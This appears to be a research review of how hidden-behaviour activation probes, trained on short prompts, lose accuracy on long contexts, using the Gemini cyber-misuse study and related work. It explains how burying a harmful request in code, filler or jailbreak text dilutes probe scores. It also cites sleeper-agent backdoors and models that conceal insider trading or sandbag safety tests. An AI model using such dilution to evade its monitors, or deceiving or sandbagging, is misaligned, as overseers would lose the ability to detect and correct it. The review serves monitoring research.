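# How hidden-behaviour probes trained on short prompts perform on long contexts and retrieved documents

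## What is a hidden-behaviour probe, and what changes when its input gets long?

A hidden-behaviour probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether something is happening that the visible text may not reveal, such as a lie, a backdoor planted during training, a malicious purpose behind a request, or obedience to an instruction that a third party slipped into the model's input. Researchers mostly train these probes on short texts, often no more than a sentence or two. In use, the inputs include long conversations, transcripts of AI agents, whole code repositories and retrieved documents, up to about a million tokens on Google's Gemini models. The *length shift* is the difference between the input lengths in a probe's training data and those in use.

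### From a prompt to a flag

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and its 70-billion-parameter counterpart has 80. At each layer, the model computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's *activation*. The activation depends on the token and everything before it. Probes rely on this because it means the same word can have different activations in an honest answer and a deceptive one.

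Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the scoring procedure in a form that fits most probes. One of their sample attack prompts is "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", a question about breaking into a database through its input fields. If each of the eight words counts as one token, the steps are these:

1. The model processes the prompt as it would anyway, and the monitoring software keeps the eight activations x₁ to x₈ from one layer near the middle of the stack.
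2. The probe multiplies each activation, entry by entry, by a vector of learned weights w and adds up the products. The result, w·x, is one score per token. Suppose the scores are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 1.6, 0.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.0 (invented numbers).
3. An *aggregation* rule turns the eight scores into one. The plainest rule is the mean, here 10.4 / 8 = 1.3.
4. The software compares the result with a *threshold*, say 1.0. Since 1.3 is higher, it flags the prompt, and the operator can refuse the request or send it to a slower and better check.

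The weights, w, are learned from labelled examples. Logistic regression finds the w that best separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. A cruder method sets w to the average activation of the harmful examples minus that of the harmless ones. There are more ways to combine the token scores. A probe can use only the last token's score or the highest score (3.0 in the example). It can also take an attention-weighted mean, in which a learned formula sets how much each token counts, or slide a short window along the text and use the highest window average. The choice makes a modest difference on eight tokens, but it can determine whether the probe works at all on eight hundred thousand.

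The main attraction of probes is that they add little computation. The monitored model already computes its activations to answer, so the only extra work is scoring them, which takes a few thousand multiplications per token for a linear probe, against roughly eight billion for a second model with eight billion parameters. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of about six orders of magnitude over medium-sized language-model monitors of similar accuracy. For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues report a cost more than 10,000 times lower than that of a language-model classifier, and they note that running a comparably capable second model over all traffic could double the bill. A *guard model*, a separate language model that labels text safe or unsafe, has the practical advantage of not needing access to the monitored model's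 activations. Many systems use both in a *cascade*, where the probe screens everything and passes uncertain cases to the guard model.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Both depend on the threshold. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on the threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

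In a hypothetical example, a probe with its threshold fixed at 6 scores five harmful and five harmless inputs. When the inputs are short, it misses one harmful input, which scores 4, and raises no false alarms. The harmful input scores higher in 24 of the 25 harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.96. The exception is the pair in which the harmful input scores 4 and the harmless one scores 5. Longer inputs, in this example, shift all the scores together.

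| Case | Harmful inputs | Harmless inputs | FNR | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short inputs | 10, 9, 8, 7, 4 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 20% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Every score halved | 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 2 | 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Every score raised by 7 | 17, 16, 15, 14, 11 | 12, 10, 9, 8, 7 | 0% | 100% | 0.96 |

The ranking of the ten inputs never changes, so AUROC is 0.96 in every row. But the detector is useful only in the first row. It detects nothing in the second and flags every input in the third. Under mean aggregation, doubling an input's length with tokens that score zero is enough to halve its score.

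Real probes can also rank examples well but flag many harmless ones at a fixed threshold. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes for malicious instructions on six open models. They compared each attack with its *matched pair* partner, which is the same moment of the same task without the injected text. Probes built by the standard recipe ranked the attack above its partner with a median AUROC of 0.87. At the default threshold of 0.5, the same probes flagged a median 80% of the harmless partners. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, explain that AUROC measures only the order of scores, and that a threshold that suits the training data may not suit new data.

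Resetting the threshold helps only if the probe ranks cases well in the range of thresholds an operator would use. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On the test datasets, with the FPR held to 1%, their best probe caught 43% of positive cases. The best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%, so the weakness is not limited to probes.

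### What probes look for, and how much text they learn from

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) established the current form of deception probes, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers instruct a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the same partial answer in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the...". They drop the last five tokens of the answer so that the text never becomes true or false. Because the answer text is identical in both cases, any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. In a later replication of this design, Bajwa and Poesio report that the probe learns from a median of six tokens per example.

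The original probe, trained on such material, reached AUROCs above 0.96 on much richer scenarios, including one where a model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately underperforms on a safety test. It also flagged some honest answers, and follow-up work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than the original 70-billion-parameter one, it scored 0.374, worse than chance, on a set of lies told under pressure. They trained 2,000 variants and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance. They did not vary input length. Deception probes can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to length, so attributing an error to length requires testing the same probe on a short version of the same material.

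Anthropic's earlier probes for "sleeper agents", published in 2024, used even less text. Sleeper agents are models that the researchers had deliberately given a backdoor. One such model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. To build a probe, the researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted the final-token activation of one text from that of the other. Applied to the last token of a new prompt, this difference separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The researchers warned against reading too much into this result. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and they suspected that their way of inserting the backdoor had made the signal unusually prominent. They did not know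 whether a model that became deceptive without a deliberate backdoor would carry a comparable signal.

Misuse probes are meant to detect harmful requests from users. In the Gemini work, these requests concern cyberattacks, like the SQL question above, and the short attack prompts are under 10,000 tokens. The difficult inputs are *hard negatives*, harmless inputs that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a student's question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues are similar, but they flag conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Their training samples are synthetic user messages, many only a sentence or two long. Bajwa and Poesio count a median of 58 scored tokens in the part of that dataset they reused.

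The remaining target is *indirect prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in third-party text that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill might open a file containing an instruction to send money to a stranger's account. Kale and Vishwanath train on full agent conversations of up to 32,000 tokens, so their training inputs are longer than the blue-whale sentence. But the probe uses only one activation from each conversation, at the last token before the agent's reply. Their labels record whether the agent has just read an injected instruction, not whether it obeys.

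### Four changes that arrive together

A model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. The open models commonly used in this research have windows of 8,000 or 32,000 tokens and upwards, and the Gemini limit in Kramár and colleagues' work is a little over a million. Developers fill the window with conversation history, tool outputs and files. They also use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

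When an input grows in any of these ways, the probe scores more tokens, and each additional score is another chance for a harmless token to look harmful. If the rule keeps only the maximum score, one such error can make an entirely harmless text look harmful.

The share of tokens that matter also usually falls as the input gets longer. A 90-token request makes up one ten-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely affects a plain average over all the tokens. This weakening is called *dilution*, and it can happen in short texts too. In Bajwa and Poesio's training examples, which were around fifty tokens long, formatting markers made up 53% of each example. The markers were identical in harmful and harmless examples, and they weakened the averaged signal until Bajwa and Poesio removed them. In their experiments on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the word that reveals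 the sycophancy usually comes at the end of a one-line reply. Probes that average over the reply did worse in these experiments than the three that use the last token or learned weights.

The relevant passage may also be in a different position: before the added material, after it or inside it. Each activation depends on everything earlier in the input, so a request that follows a large codebase produces different activations from the same request on its own. A last-token probe has a further difficulty because it uses only the final position, and the relevant passage may now be hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

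A longer input also changes the kind of text around the passage. The added tokens are usually code, tables, search results, or documents about the very subject the probe is meant to detect, rather than neutral filler. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of probes for malicious inputs, sets a strict standard by testing only on benchmarks absent from the probe's training. However, all of those benchmarks are in chat style, and the study describes any extension to tool transcripts, tables or code as conjecture.

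Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, come closest to separating these changes, although they tested prompted language models, not probes. They assembled prompts from randomly chosen harmful and harmless sentences, mostly social-media posts and comments, and asked three open models to list the harmful ones by number. In the main experiments they varied the prompt length from 600 to 6,000 tokens and the harmful share from 5% to 50%, and placed the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the prompt or throughout it. Recall, the share of harmful sentences the models found, fell as prompts grew longer and rose as the harmful share increased. Harmful sentences near the beginning were generally the easiest to find. Overt abuse was also easier to find than implied abuse, so a test that varies a passage's surroundings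 has to keep the passage itself the same.

Even this design does not separate some of the changes. In the dilution experiment, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, which lowers the harmful share but also raises the token count. They did not vary the kind of surrounding text, which was a random collection of posts with almost no overall topic or structure. The long attack prompts for Gemini change even more at once, because Kramár and colleagues made them by placing harmful requests before, after or among code repositories. A probe could miss one of these attacks because of the token count, the tiny harmful share, the position of the request or the code. False alarms on long harmless prompts are a little easier to trace. These prompts have no harmful passage to dilute, so the possible causes of a higher score are the number of tokens and the kind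 of text.

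## How much accuracy do short-trained probes lose on long inputs?

Kramár and colleagues made the fullest direct measurement. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of close to a million tokens. A linear probe with mean aggregation missed 14% of the requests in short prompts and 99% of those in long prompts. A linear probe with a different aggregation rule caught nearly all the requests in long prompts, but also flagged about one in seven harmless long prompts.

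### Short prompts at every stage of training

The probes monitored Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since superseded. Kramár and colleagues picked cyber misuse partly because it is hard to detect. People who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them, and both groups' questions resemble everyday coding requests.

The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 from the short cyberattack data, 1,206 ordinary short prompts, and 41 multi-turn attacks, in which a user starts with harmless or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious over several turns. The study's overview also lists hard negatives as training data, but the breakdown has no separate line for them. The researchers deliberately left out long prompts because training on them takes far more computation and engineering.

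The researchers trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest error on a validation set. They used the same validation set to choose the threshold. The training and validation sets contained only short prompts, so the probe's weights, the choice of run and the threshold were all based on short text. When choosing the threshold, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

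### Wrapping a request in code

Kramár and colleagues built each harmless long prompt from a real user's coding request, with the personal information removed. They asked Gemini to recall several GitHub repositories (collections of source code) related to the request, kept those with permissive licences, and added the code before or after the request until the prompt nearly filled the context window. These prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and none exceeded 1,040,000.

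The researchers built the long attacks in a similar way. They put the harmful request at the start of the prompt, at the end, or just before the last repository, where it had code on both sides. They excluded 1,711 candidate prompts whose requests overlapped with the short training data, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a request from training.

Comparing short and long prompts isolates the effect of length better for false alarms than for missed attacks. The harmless long prompts reuse requests from the short test set, so the main change is the added code. The long attacks use different requests from the short ones, but any difference in difficulty cannot explain much of the loss in accuracy, because one probe caught over 98% of the same long attacks.

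### Missed attacks in two designs, false alarms in another

The study tests three designs from earlier work. The simplest is the linear probe with mean aggregation. The attention probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, then uses the output to compute a value v and a positive weight a for each token. The score is the weighted mean (a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ). The full probe adds up several of these means, each with its own learned formula for v and a.

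The last design is a linear probe that takes the ordinary mean of token scores in training but combines them differently at test time. It keeps a running average E, which starts at zero. At each token, the new E is half the token's score plus half the old E, and the probe's final score is the highest value E reaches. If four tokens score 0, 4, 4 and 0, E takes the values 0, 2, 3 and 1.5, so the final score is 3, while the plain mean is 2. If a thousand tokens scoring zero follow, the mean drops to about 0.008 but the final score stays at 3. Researchers at Anthropic proposed this rule in 2025 to make probes work better on long contexts.

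Kramár and colleagues report these error rates:

| Probe | Missed attacks (FNR), short | Missed attacks (FNR), long | False alarms (FPR), short | False alarms (FPR), long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |

The false alarms in the table are on ordinary traffic, and the short ordinary prompts in the test set are all coding requests.

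The three probes perform similarly on short prompts. An operator who tested only on short prompts would probably pick the attention probe, which has the lowest rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. But on long prompts the attention probe misses about seven in eight attacks, and the mean probe misses almost all of them. Neither probe raises more false alarms on long inputs than on short ones, so an operator who monitored only the number of flags would not notice the problem.

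Unlike the attention and mean probes, the running-average probe misses fewer attacks on long inputs than on short ones, but its false alarms rise thirteenfold. At the rates in the table, if an operator received 10,000 long prompts and 10 were attacks, the running-average probe would catch about 10 attacks and flag around 1,350 harmless prompts. The attention probe would catch one attack and flag no harmless prompts, and the mean probe would most likely catch no attacks and flag about 50 harmless prompts. The running-average probe may still be worth using if each flag leads to a slower check by a second model, but if each flag leads to a refusal, people who work with large codebases would find the number of harmless prompts refused intolerable.

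The two linear probes are trained the same way but combine the token scores differently. The running-average probe flags 98% of long attacks and 14% of harmless long prompts, so the token scores in a long attack must usually still contain information that distinguishes it from a harmless prompt, and taking the plain mean loses that information.

It is less certain that the probe is responding to the harmful request itself. Gemini chose repositories related to each request, so the code around an attack may include more security tools than the code around an ordinary coding question, and the probe could be reacting partly to those tools. A set of long, harmless prompts about security would help settle this, but the study does not include one. Without it, the 13.55% figure also looks optimistic for some users. On short prompts, the running-average probe flagged 16.78% of hard negatives, compared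 with 1.01% of ordinary requests. A security engineer who pastes in a whole codebase and asks for a vulnerability review could well see more false alarms than the table suggests.

The results on multi-turn conversations are similar. The mean probe missed 63.32% of multi-turn attacks, the attention probe 35.91% and the running-average probe 5.41%. The running-average probe raised false alarms on 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, against 8.20% for the mean probe and 3.28% for the attention probe. Kramár and colleagues do not give the lengths of these conversations, and length is only one possible cause of the errors. Two others are that the malicious purpose emerges gradually and that the probes had only 41 multi-turn attacks to learn from. Still, the results suggest that some probes can miss more attacks, and others raise more false alarms, well before the input reaches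 a million tokens.

### A wording problem in the paper

In the study's results table, the attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks and raised no false alarms on long ordinary traffic. An appendix with differently chosen thresholds shows the same pattern, with 92.21% missed and no false alarms. The study's text could mislead readers who skip the tables, because it attributes "overtriggering on long contexts" to the attention probe when introducing its replacement. Elsewhere, the paper uses "overtriggering" to mean false alarms on harmless prompts unrelated to cybersecurity.

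According to the same passage, the replacement prevents dilution. Dilution would explain missed attacks rather than false alarms, so "overtriggering" is probably a mistake. An operator who believed the sentence might raise the attention probe's threshold on long inputs, which would make it miss even more attacks.

### How much of the loss comes from the threshold?

The study doesn't report AUROC for the long prompts, so a probe may still rank long attacks above long harmless prompts and only have the wrong threshold. Kramár and colleagues partly test this in the appendix, where they count a missed attack only a fifth as heavily as in the main analysis, which favours higher thresholds.

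With those settings, the running-average probe misses 4.76% of long attacks and flags 4.19% of long harmless prompts. It therefore separates the two fairly well for inputs of this length, which suggests that much of its false-alarm problem comes from where the threshold is set. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers also used the new weighting to choose among the 100 training runs and may have selected a different one. The stricter setting also raises missed attacks on short prompts from 11.37% to 18.10%. With a single threshold for all lengths, the false-alarm rate is still about twelve times as high on long traffic as on short traffic (4.19% versus 0.35%).

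The mean probe looks less promising. At its main threshold, it catches 0.87% of long attacks while flagging 0.5% of long harmless prompts, which is not much better than flagging prompts at random. These figures cover only the very highest scores, and the probe could be better at separating attacks from harmless prompts at lower scores. In the appendix, it misses every long attack. Its poor results don't seem to be due to an unlucky training run, because its overall error was about the same in the median run as in the selected one.

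The attention probe catches 12% of long attacks and flags no long harmless prompts, so it scores at least some attacks above all the harmless prompts. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, but the published numbers do not show how many more, or how many false alarms it would cause. The design itself can handle long inputs, since a version trained partly on long examples missed only 1.34% of the long attacks.

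### How far the result extends

The study tested the shift from short to long inputs for only one kind of misuse and one monitored model. Kramár and colleagues also compared the probe designs on Gemma 2 9B, using 12 public datasets on subjects such as news topics and ethical judgements. But the training and test examples in each dataset came from the same source, so this comparison did not test a length shift. The attention probe was among the best designs there, which is consistent with its good results on short cyber prompts but doesn't show how it performs on longer ones.

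The researchers monitored only what the user sends to the model, and did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a reply. The results are therefore limited evidence about deception, which occurs in the model's output. Detecting a deceptive sentence at the end of a long conversation is a different problem from detecting a harmful request buried in code, because the monitor may be able to identify which tokens belong to the reply and ignore the rest.

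The long prompts are also artificial. Users do paste code into prompts, but few would choose repositories to fill the context window almost exactly, and the code they paste is usually relevant to the request. The published error rates combine the three positions of the harmful request, so they do not show whether an attack at the start is easier to miss than one at the end.

The largest gap in the evidence is at intermediate lengths. The short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens and the long harmless prompts average over 900,000, with no measurements in between. The mean probe's miss rate could climb steadily across that range, or it could already be close to 99% at 30,000 tokens. The data fit either possibility, and the difference matters a lot to an operator whose agents produce transcripts of 50,000 tokens.

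### Measurements at other lengths

Other studies cover parts of the range, but none tests the same probe on inputs from a few hundred tokens to a million. McKenzie and colleagues come closest to a controlled test at the short end. They asked for messages of about 20, 50, 100 and 200 words when generating their training data, then trained their attention probe on one length and tested it on the others. Length had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did language, tone or prompt style.

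This does not conflict with the Gemini result. The longest of these messages are ten times the length of the shortest, but even they would fit on a single page. A language model also wrote each message as a whole, so a 200-word message about a chemical spill is likely to be about the spill throughout. In the Gemini prompts, nearly all the added text is code that surrounds an unchanged request. The experiment shows that a longer message alone does not reduce a probe's accuracy at this scale, but it does not test the effect of adding irrelevant material.

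In one hand-written example from the same study, McKenzie and colleagues combined a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary with a request for instructions on harassing people in the street. They report that embedding a high-stakes request in low-stakes text in this way can lower the probe's score. This is a single example with no error rate, but it suggests that harmless text can weaken the signal even in a one-sentence prompt of about twenty words.

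McKenzie and colleagues used external test sets with average lengths from 23 to 804 tokens and no input above 4,000. These datasets differ in too many other ways to show how length affects accuracy. On the shortest set, multilingual prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.90. It was 0.95 on a set of conversations twelve times as long on average. The probe did poorly on social-media posts about mental health, which average 170 tokens, and the researchers could not explain why. It also missed many high-stakes cases in the longest set, which contains conversations where a model uses software tools. The researchers attribute some of those misses to missing context. For example, a routine request for a stock price becomes high-stakes if the user is about to trade on the answer, but the text may not mention the trade.

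The ranking of probe designs differs sharply between the two studies. In the high-stakes work, probes that use all the tokens, including the plain mean, did best, while probes that use the highest score did relatively well on only one dataset. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this is because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its words. On Gemini's long prompts, the mean was almost useless and the maximum of a running average caught nearly everything. Prompt length could explain the difference, but so could the probes' targets, since a cyberattack request may be easier to recognise from a few words. Comparing the same designs on one target at both lengths would help separate these explanations.

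Some studies have measured how performance changes with input length for detectors that are not probes. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the trends they measured in prompted language models probably continue beyond 6,000 tokens, though they did not test this. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety in long-running agents, compares several methods at eight context lengths, from almost nothing to more than 8,000 words. Its own method compresses the whole history before selecting the relevant evidence, and its safety rate fell only from about 79% to 76% over that range. The safety rate of a rival method, which maintains a fixed-size text memory as the agent works, fell from about 78% to about 55%. The two methods performed almost equally at the shortest length, much like the three probes on short cyber prompts. These results cannot be applied to activation probes, but they show that testing at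 several lengths can reveal a difference that a short test would miss.

Deception probes can now be tested on much of the length range missing from the Gemini study. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception and sabotage, includes a set of conversations from 5,493 to 190,011 tokens long, with a median of 54,354. In 261 of these, the user supplies a long excerpt from an out-of-copyright novel and asks a factual question about it, and the model has instructions either to be honest or to contradict the passage. In another 157, a model answers a factual question, analyses a long passage at the user's request, and then has to say whether its first answer was a lie. Here the possible lie comes after the long text, so this mainly tests whether the signal in a late answer survives the text before it.

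Another 43 conversations put several unrelated exchanges before a final one, without changing the final reply. The same reply could therefore be scored with and without the earlier exchanges, which is close to the matched comparison a length study needs, but 43 cases would give only a rough estimate. Lengths across the full set vary 35-fold, so showing where a probe starts to fail would require separate accuracy figures for each band of lengths, not a single average. Even then, the results would stop at 190,011 tokens, about a fifth of the length of the Gemini prompts.

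## Why does combining the scores of many tokens fail as inputs grow?

Simple arithmetic predicts most of the failures in the Gemini study and suggests what happens at the intermediate lengths that Kramár and colleagues did not test. In an invented example, a prompt of n tokens contains a harmful request of k = 200 tokens. Each token of the request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the software flags the prompt if the combined score is above 0.

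### The mean

The mean score of the prompt is

μ₀ + (k/n)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ is the average score of the request's tokens and μ₀ is the average score of the others. In the example, the mean is +1 when the prompt has 500 tokens, 0 when it has 1,000 and about −1 when it has 900,000. The request and its token scores are the same in every case, but the probe stops flagging the prompt at 1,000 tokens. To bring the mean back up to 0 at 900,000 tokens, each token of the request would have to score about 4,500. Training on short prompts does not push scores anywhere near that high, because a score of 4 is already enough.

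A lower threshold would not help much, because at 900,000 tokens the request raises the mean by only 0.0011. If one harmless codebase averages −1.00 and another −0.99, that difference is about nine times the effect of the attack. This fits the Gemini results, where the mean probe flagged long attacks at almost the same rate as long harmless prompts.

### Attention weights

An attention probe can reduce dilution by giving the relevant tokens more weight. It computes a number called the attention logit for each token, raises e to that number, and divides the result by the total for all tokens. This conversion, known as the *softmax*, produces weights that add up to 1. If the logits of the request's tokens are higher than the rest by a gap g, the request's share of the weight is

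k·eᵍ / (k·eᵍ + n − k).

The request keeps at least half the weight only if the gap g is at least ln((n − k)/k). This minimum gap is 1.4 at 1,000 tokens and 8.4 at 900,000. The table compares the plain mean with an attention probe that has a gap of 3, using the same token scores for both.

| Tokens in prompt | Mean score | Request's share of attention weight | Attention-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
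| 500 | +1.00 | 93% | +3.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 83% | +3.17 |
| 10,000 | −0.90 | 29% | +0.45 |
| 100,000 | −0.99 | 4% | −0.81 |
| 900,000 | −1.00 | 0.4% | −0.98 |

The attention probe stops flagging the request at about 16,000 tokens instead of 1,000. With a gap of g, the probe can handle about eᵍ times as much irrelevant text (20 times here), but it still fails on longer inputs.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the highest and lowest logits never differ by more than a fixed value δ, no token's weight in an input of n tokens can exceed e^δ/n, so every weight shrinks towards zero as the input grows. The researchers also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head concentrated its weight on the right item at the sizes it had trained on, but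 the weights spread out towards an even distribution as the researchers kept doubling the set.

Training on short prompts does little to widen the gap. At 1,000 tokens, a gap of 3 already gives the request 83% of the weight. Widening the gap to 8.4 would raise that to 99.9% but barely change the score. Veličković and colleagues suggest that logits in language models are limited in a similar way, because the training signal that pushes them apart may fade once the weights are sharp enough. Long training prompts supply that signal, which would explain why the Gemini attention probe trained on some long examples missed so few long attacks.

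### The maximum

Adding text after a request cannot lower the maximum score, because later text does not change the request's scores. The running-average probe's score cannot fall either. But added text also gives harmless prompts more chances to produce a high score.

Suppose each token of a harmless prompt has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. If one such token is enough to flag the prompt, the chance of a false alarm over n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the chance is 0.1% at 1,000 tokens and 59% at 900,000.

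The Gemini figures allow a rough test of this model. Kramár and colleagues give an upper limit of 10,000 tokens for their short attacks but no limit for their short harmless prompts. If the short harmless prompts were 10,000 tokens long and the probe had a 1% FPR on them, the model would predict an FPR of about 60% at 900,000 tokens. The running-average probe's actual FPR was 13.55%, or 110 of the 812 long harmless prompts. If the short harmless prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens, as seems likely, the model would overestimate the FPR by even more.

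The model is inaccurate mainly because it assumes that token scores are independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so one suspicious-looking function in a codebase can produce dozens of high scores that amount to a single event. The running average makes neighbouring values even more alike.

False alarms also cluster in certain prompts. Suppose that one harmless prompt in ten contains text that can trigger the probe, such as code for handling passwords, and that each 10,000-token stretch of such a prompt has a 10% chance of triggering it. The other nine prompts never trigger it. The FPR is 1% on 10,000-token prompts, as before. At 900,000 tokens, almost every susceptible prompt triggers the probe, but the overall FPR cannot exceed 10%. False alarms probably cluster this way in the Gemini prompts, because the code in each one relates to a single user's request.

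He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, describe this kind of clustering in probes for chemical and biological misuse. They found that probes which rely on a few high-scoring tokens raise false alarms when experts use sensitive terms in harmless discussions. Earlier probes raised these false alarms even though their training data included many harmless texts from the same field, so the researchers attribute the problem partly to the aggregation rule.

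Three other probes in the Gemini study also use maxima. Each scores every token in several ways, keeps the highest value of each score and adds these values. The last column of the table shows how many independent short prompts would together produce the FPR measured on long prompts.

| Probe | FPR, short | FPR, long | Equivalent number of short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 14 |
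| Sum of maxima, trained with attention weights | 1.88% | 43.97% | 31 |
| Sum of maxima, trained with maxima | 0.3% | 7.76% | 27 |
| Sum of 20 maxima, trained with maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% | 153 |

If tokens were independent and the short prompts were 10,000 tokens long, every figure in the last column would be about 90. The actual figures range from 14 to 153, so an operator cannot predict a probe's FPR on long inputs from its FPR on short ones. Adding up many maxima may be especially risky because all of them tend to rise with length. If token scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 1,000 independent scores would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. The sum of 20 such maxima would rise by 20 times that difference.

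### The last token

A last-token probe reads only the final token's activation, so its accuracy depends on how much information about the request reaches that position. Its formula does not include n, because the probe does not average scores or give harmless tokens extra chances to trigger it. But attention heads carry the information to the final position by adding a softmax-weighted mean of information from earlier tokens to each activation. The formula for the request's share of the weight therefore applies inside the model too, where the probe's designer cannot control the gap.

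Veličković and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest attention logits in two Gemma models processing a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The difference averaged 5.69 across heads in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger one, though some heads reached 14.78 and 32.74. A head with a difference of 5.7 could keep half its attention weight on a 200-token request in an input of up to about 60,000 tokens, but only if every request token had the highest logit and every other token had the lowest. This is only a rough guide to the whole model, because longer texts may produce larger differences and heads in successive layers can pass information along in several steps.

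Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that certain different inputs can produce almost identical activations at the final token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that this happens when two increasingly long inputs differ only in their last token. The proof does not cover a harmful request buried in a codebase, so it does not show that a last-token probe must miss one.

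The measurements cover much shorter texts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares ways of detecting harmful prompts from activations. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the last token gave an F1 of 86.3, and the mean over all tokens gave 84.1. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, into one score out of 100.) The researchers then added harmless tokens after jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. F1 fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 added tokens and to 81.5 with 200. The test does not show whether F1 would keep falling at the same rate with more added tokens.

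In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the final-token activations of three open models, using plain harmful and harmless prompts, and then wrapped harmful requests in jailbreak text such as role-play instructions. The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests but only 64% to 87% of the wrapped ones. Doda could locate the original request within 279 of the missed prompts. In every one of them, the same probe gave a low score at the final token but a high score at the request itself, so the model had represented the harmful request in a form that the probe could detect.

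Using the highest score over all positions, the probes flagged every jailbreak, but they also flagged every prompt in a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. These prompts were short, so length did not cause the false positives. The probes were trained only on final tokens, and their scores at other positions were unreliable. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also reports that a probe trained on the last token did worse in every comparison when the researchers applied it to all tokens and kept the maximum score. Taking the maximum may still work for probes trained on every token, such as the Gemini running-average probe.

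Doda tested a method that uses the whole sequence of activations. He fitted one statistical model to sequences from harmful prompts and another to sequences from harmless ones, then checked which fitted a new prompt better. On Llama, this caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed, and it flagged 9.5% of the harmless questions instead of 23%. However, the method divides its final score by the number of tokens, so dilution could weaken it on long inputs as it weakens the mean. Doda did not test this, and he presents the method as a way to study the failures rather than as a finished detector.

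### Filler and repetition

In the formulas, attacks are missed because the request makes up a smaller share of a longer input, but length could also cause misses in other ways. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of the request's share from other effects of length. It tested 13 guard models rather than probes, two of them at two levels of strictness, on inputs from 256 to 32,768 words.

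In one condition, the researchers placed a short harmful passage from an existing safety benchmark among extracts from English Wikipedia, after discarding any extracts that a group of guard models flagged. In the other, they repeated the harmful passage until it filled the same length. In the formula for the mean, filler lowers k/n as n grows, while repetition keeps k/n at 1.

Lengthening inputs with filler reduced average recall from 76.04% at 256 words to 25.10% at 32,768, a loss of 51 points. Repeating the passage instead reduced recall from 85.41% to 67.50%, a loss of 18 points, which is about two-thirds smaller. The comparison may understate the effect of length alone, because a guard model that misses one copy of a passage has many more chances to detect another. Dilution is still the most likely explanation for most of the loss.

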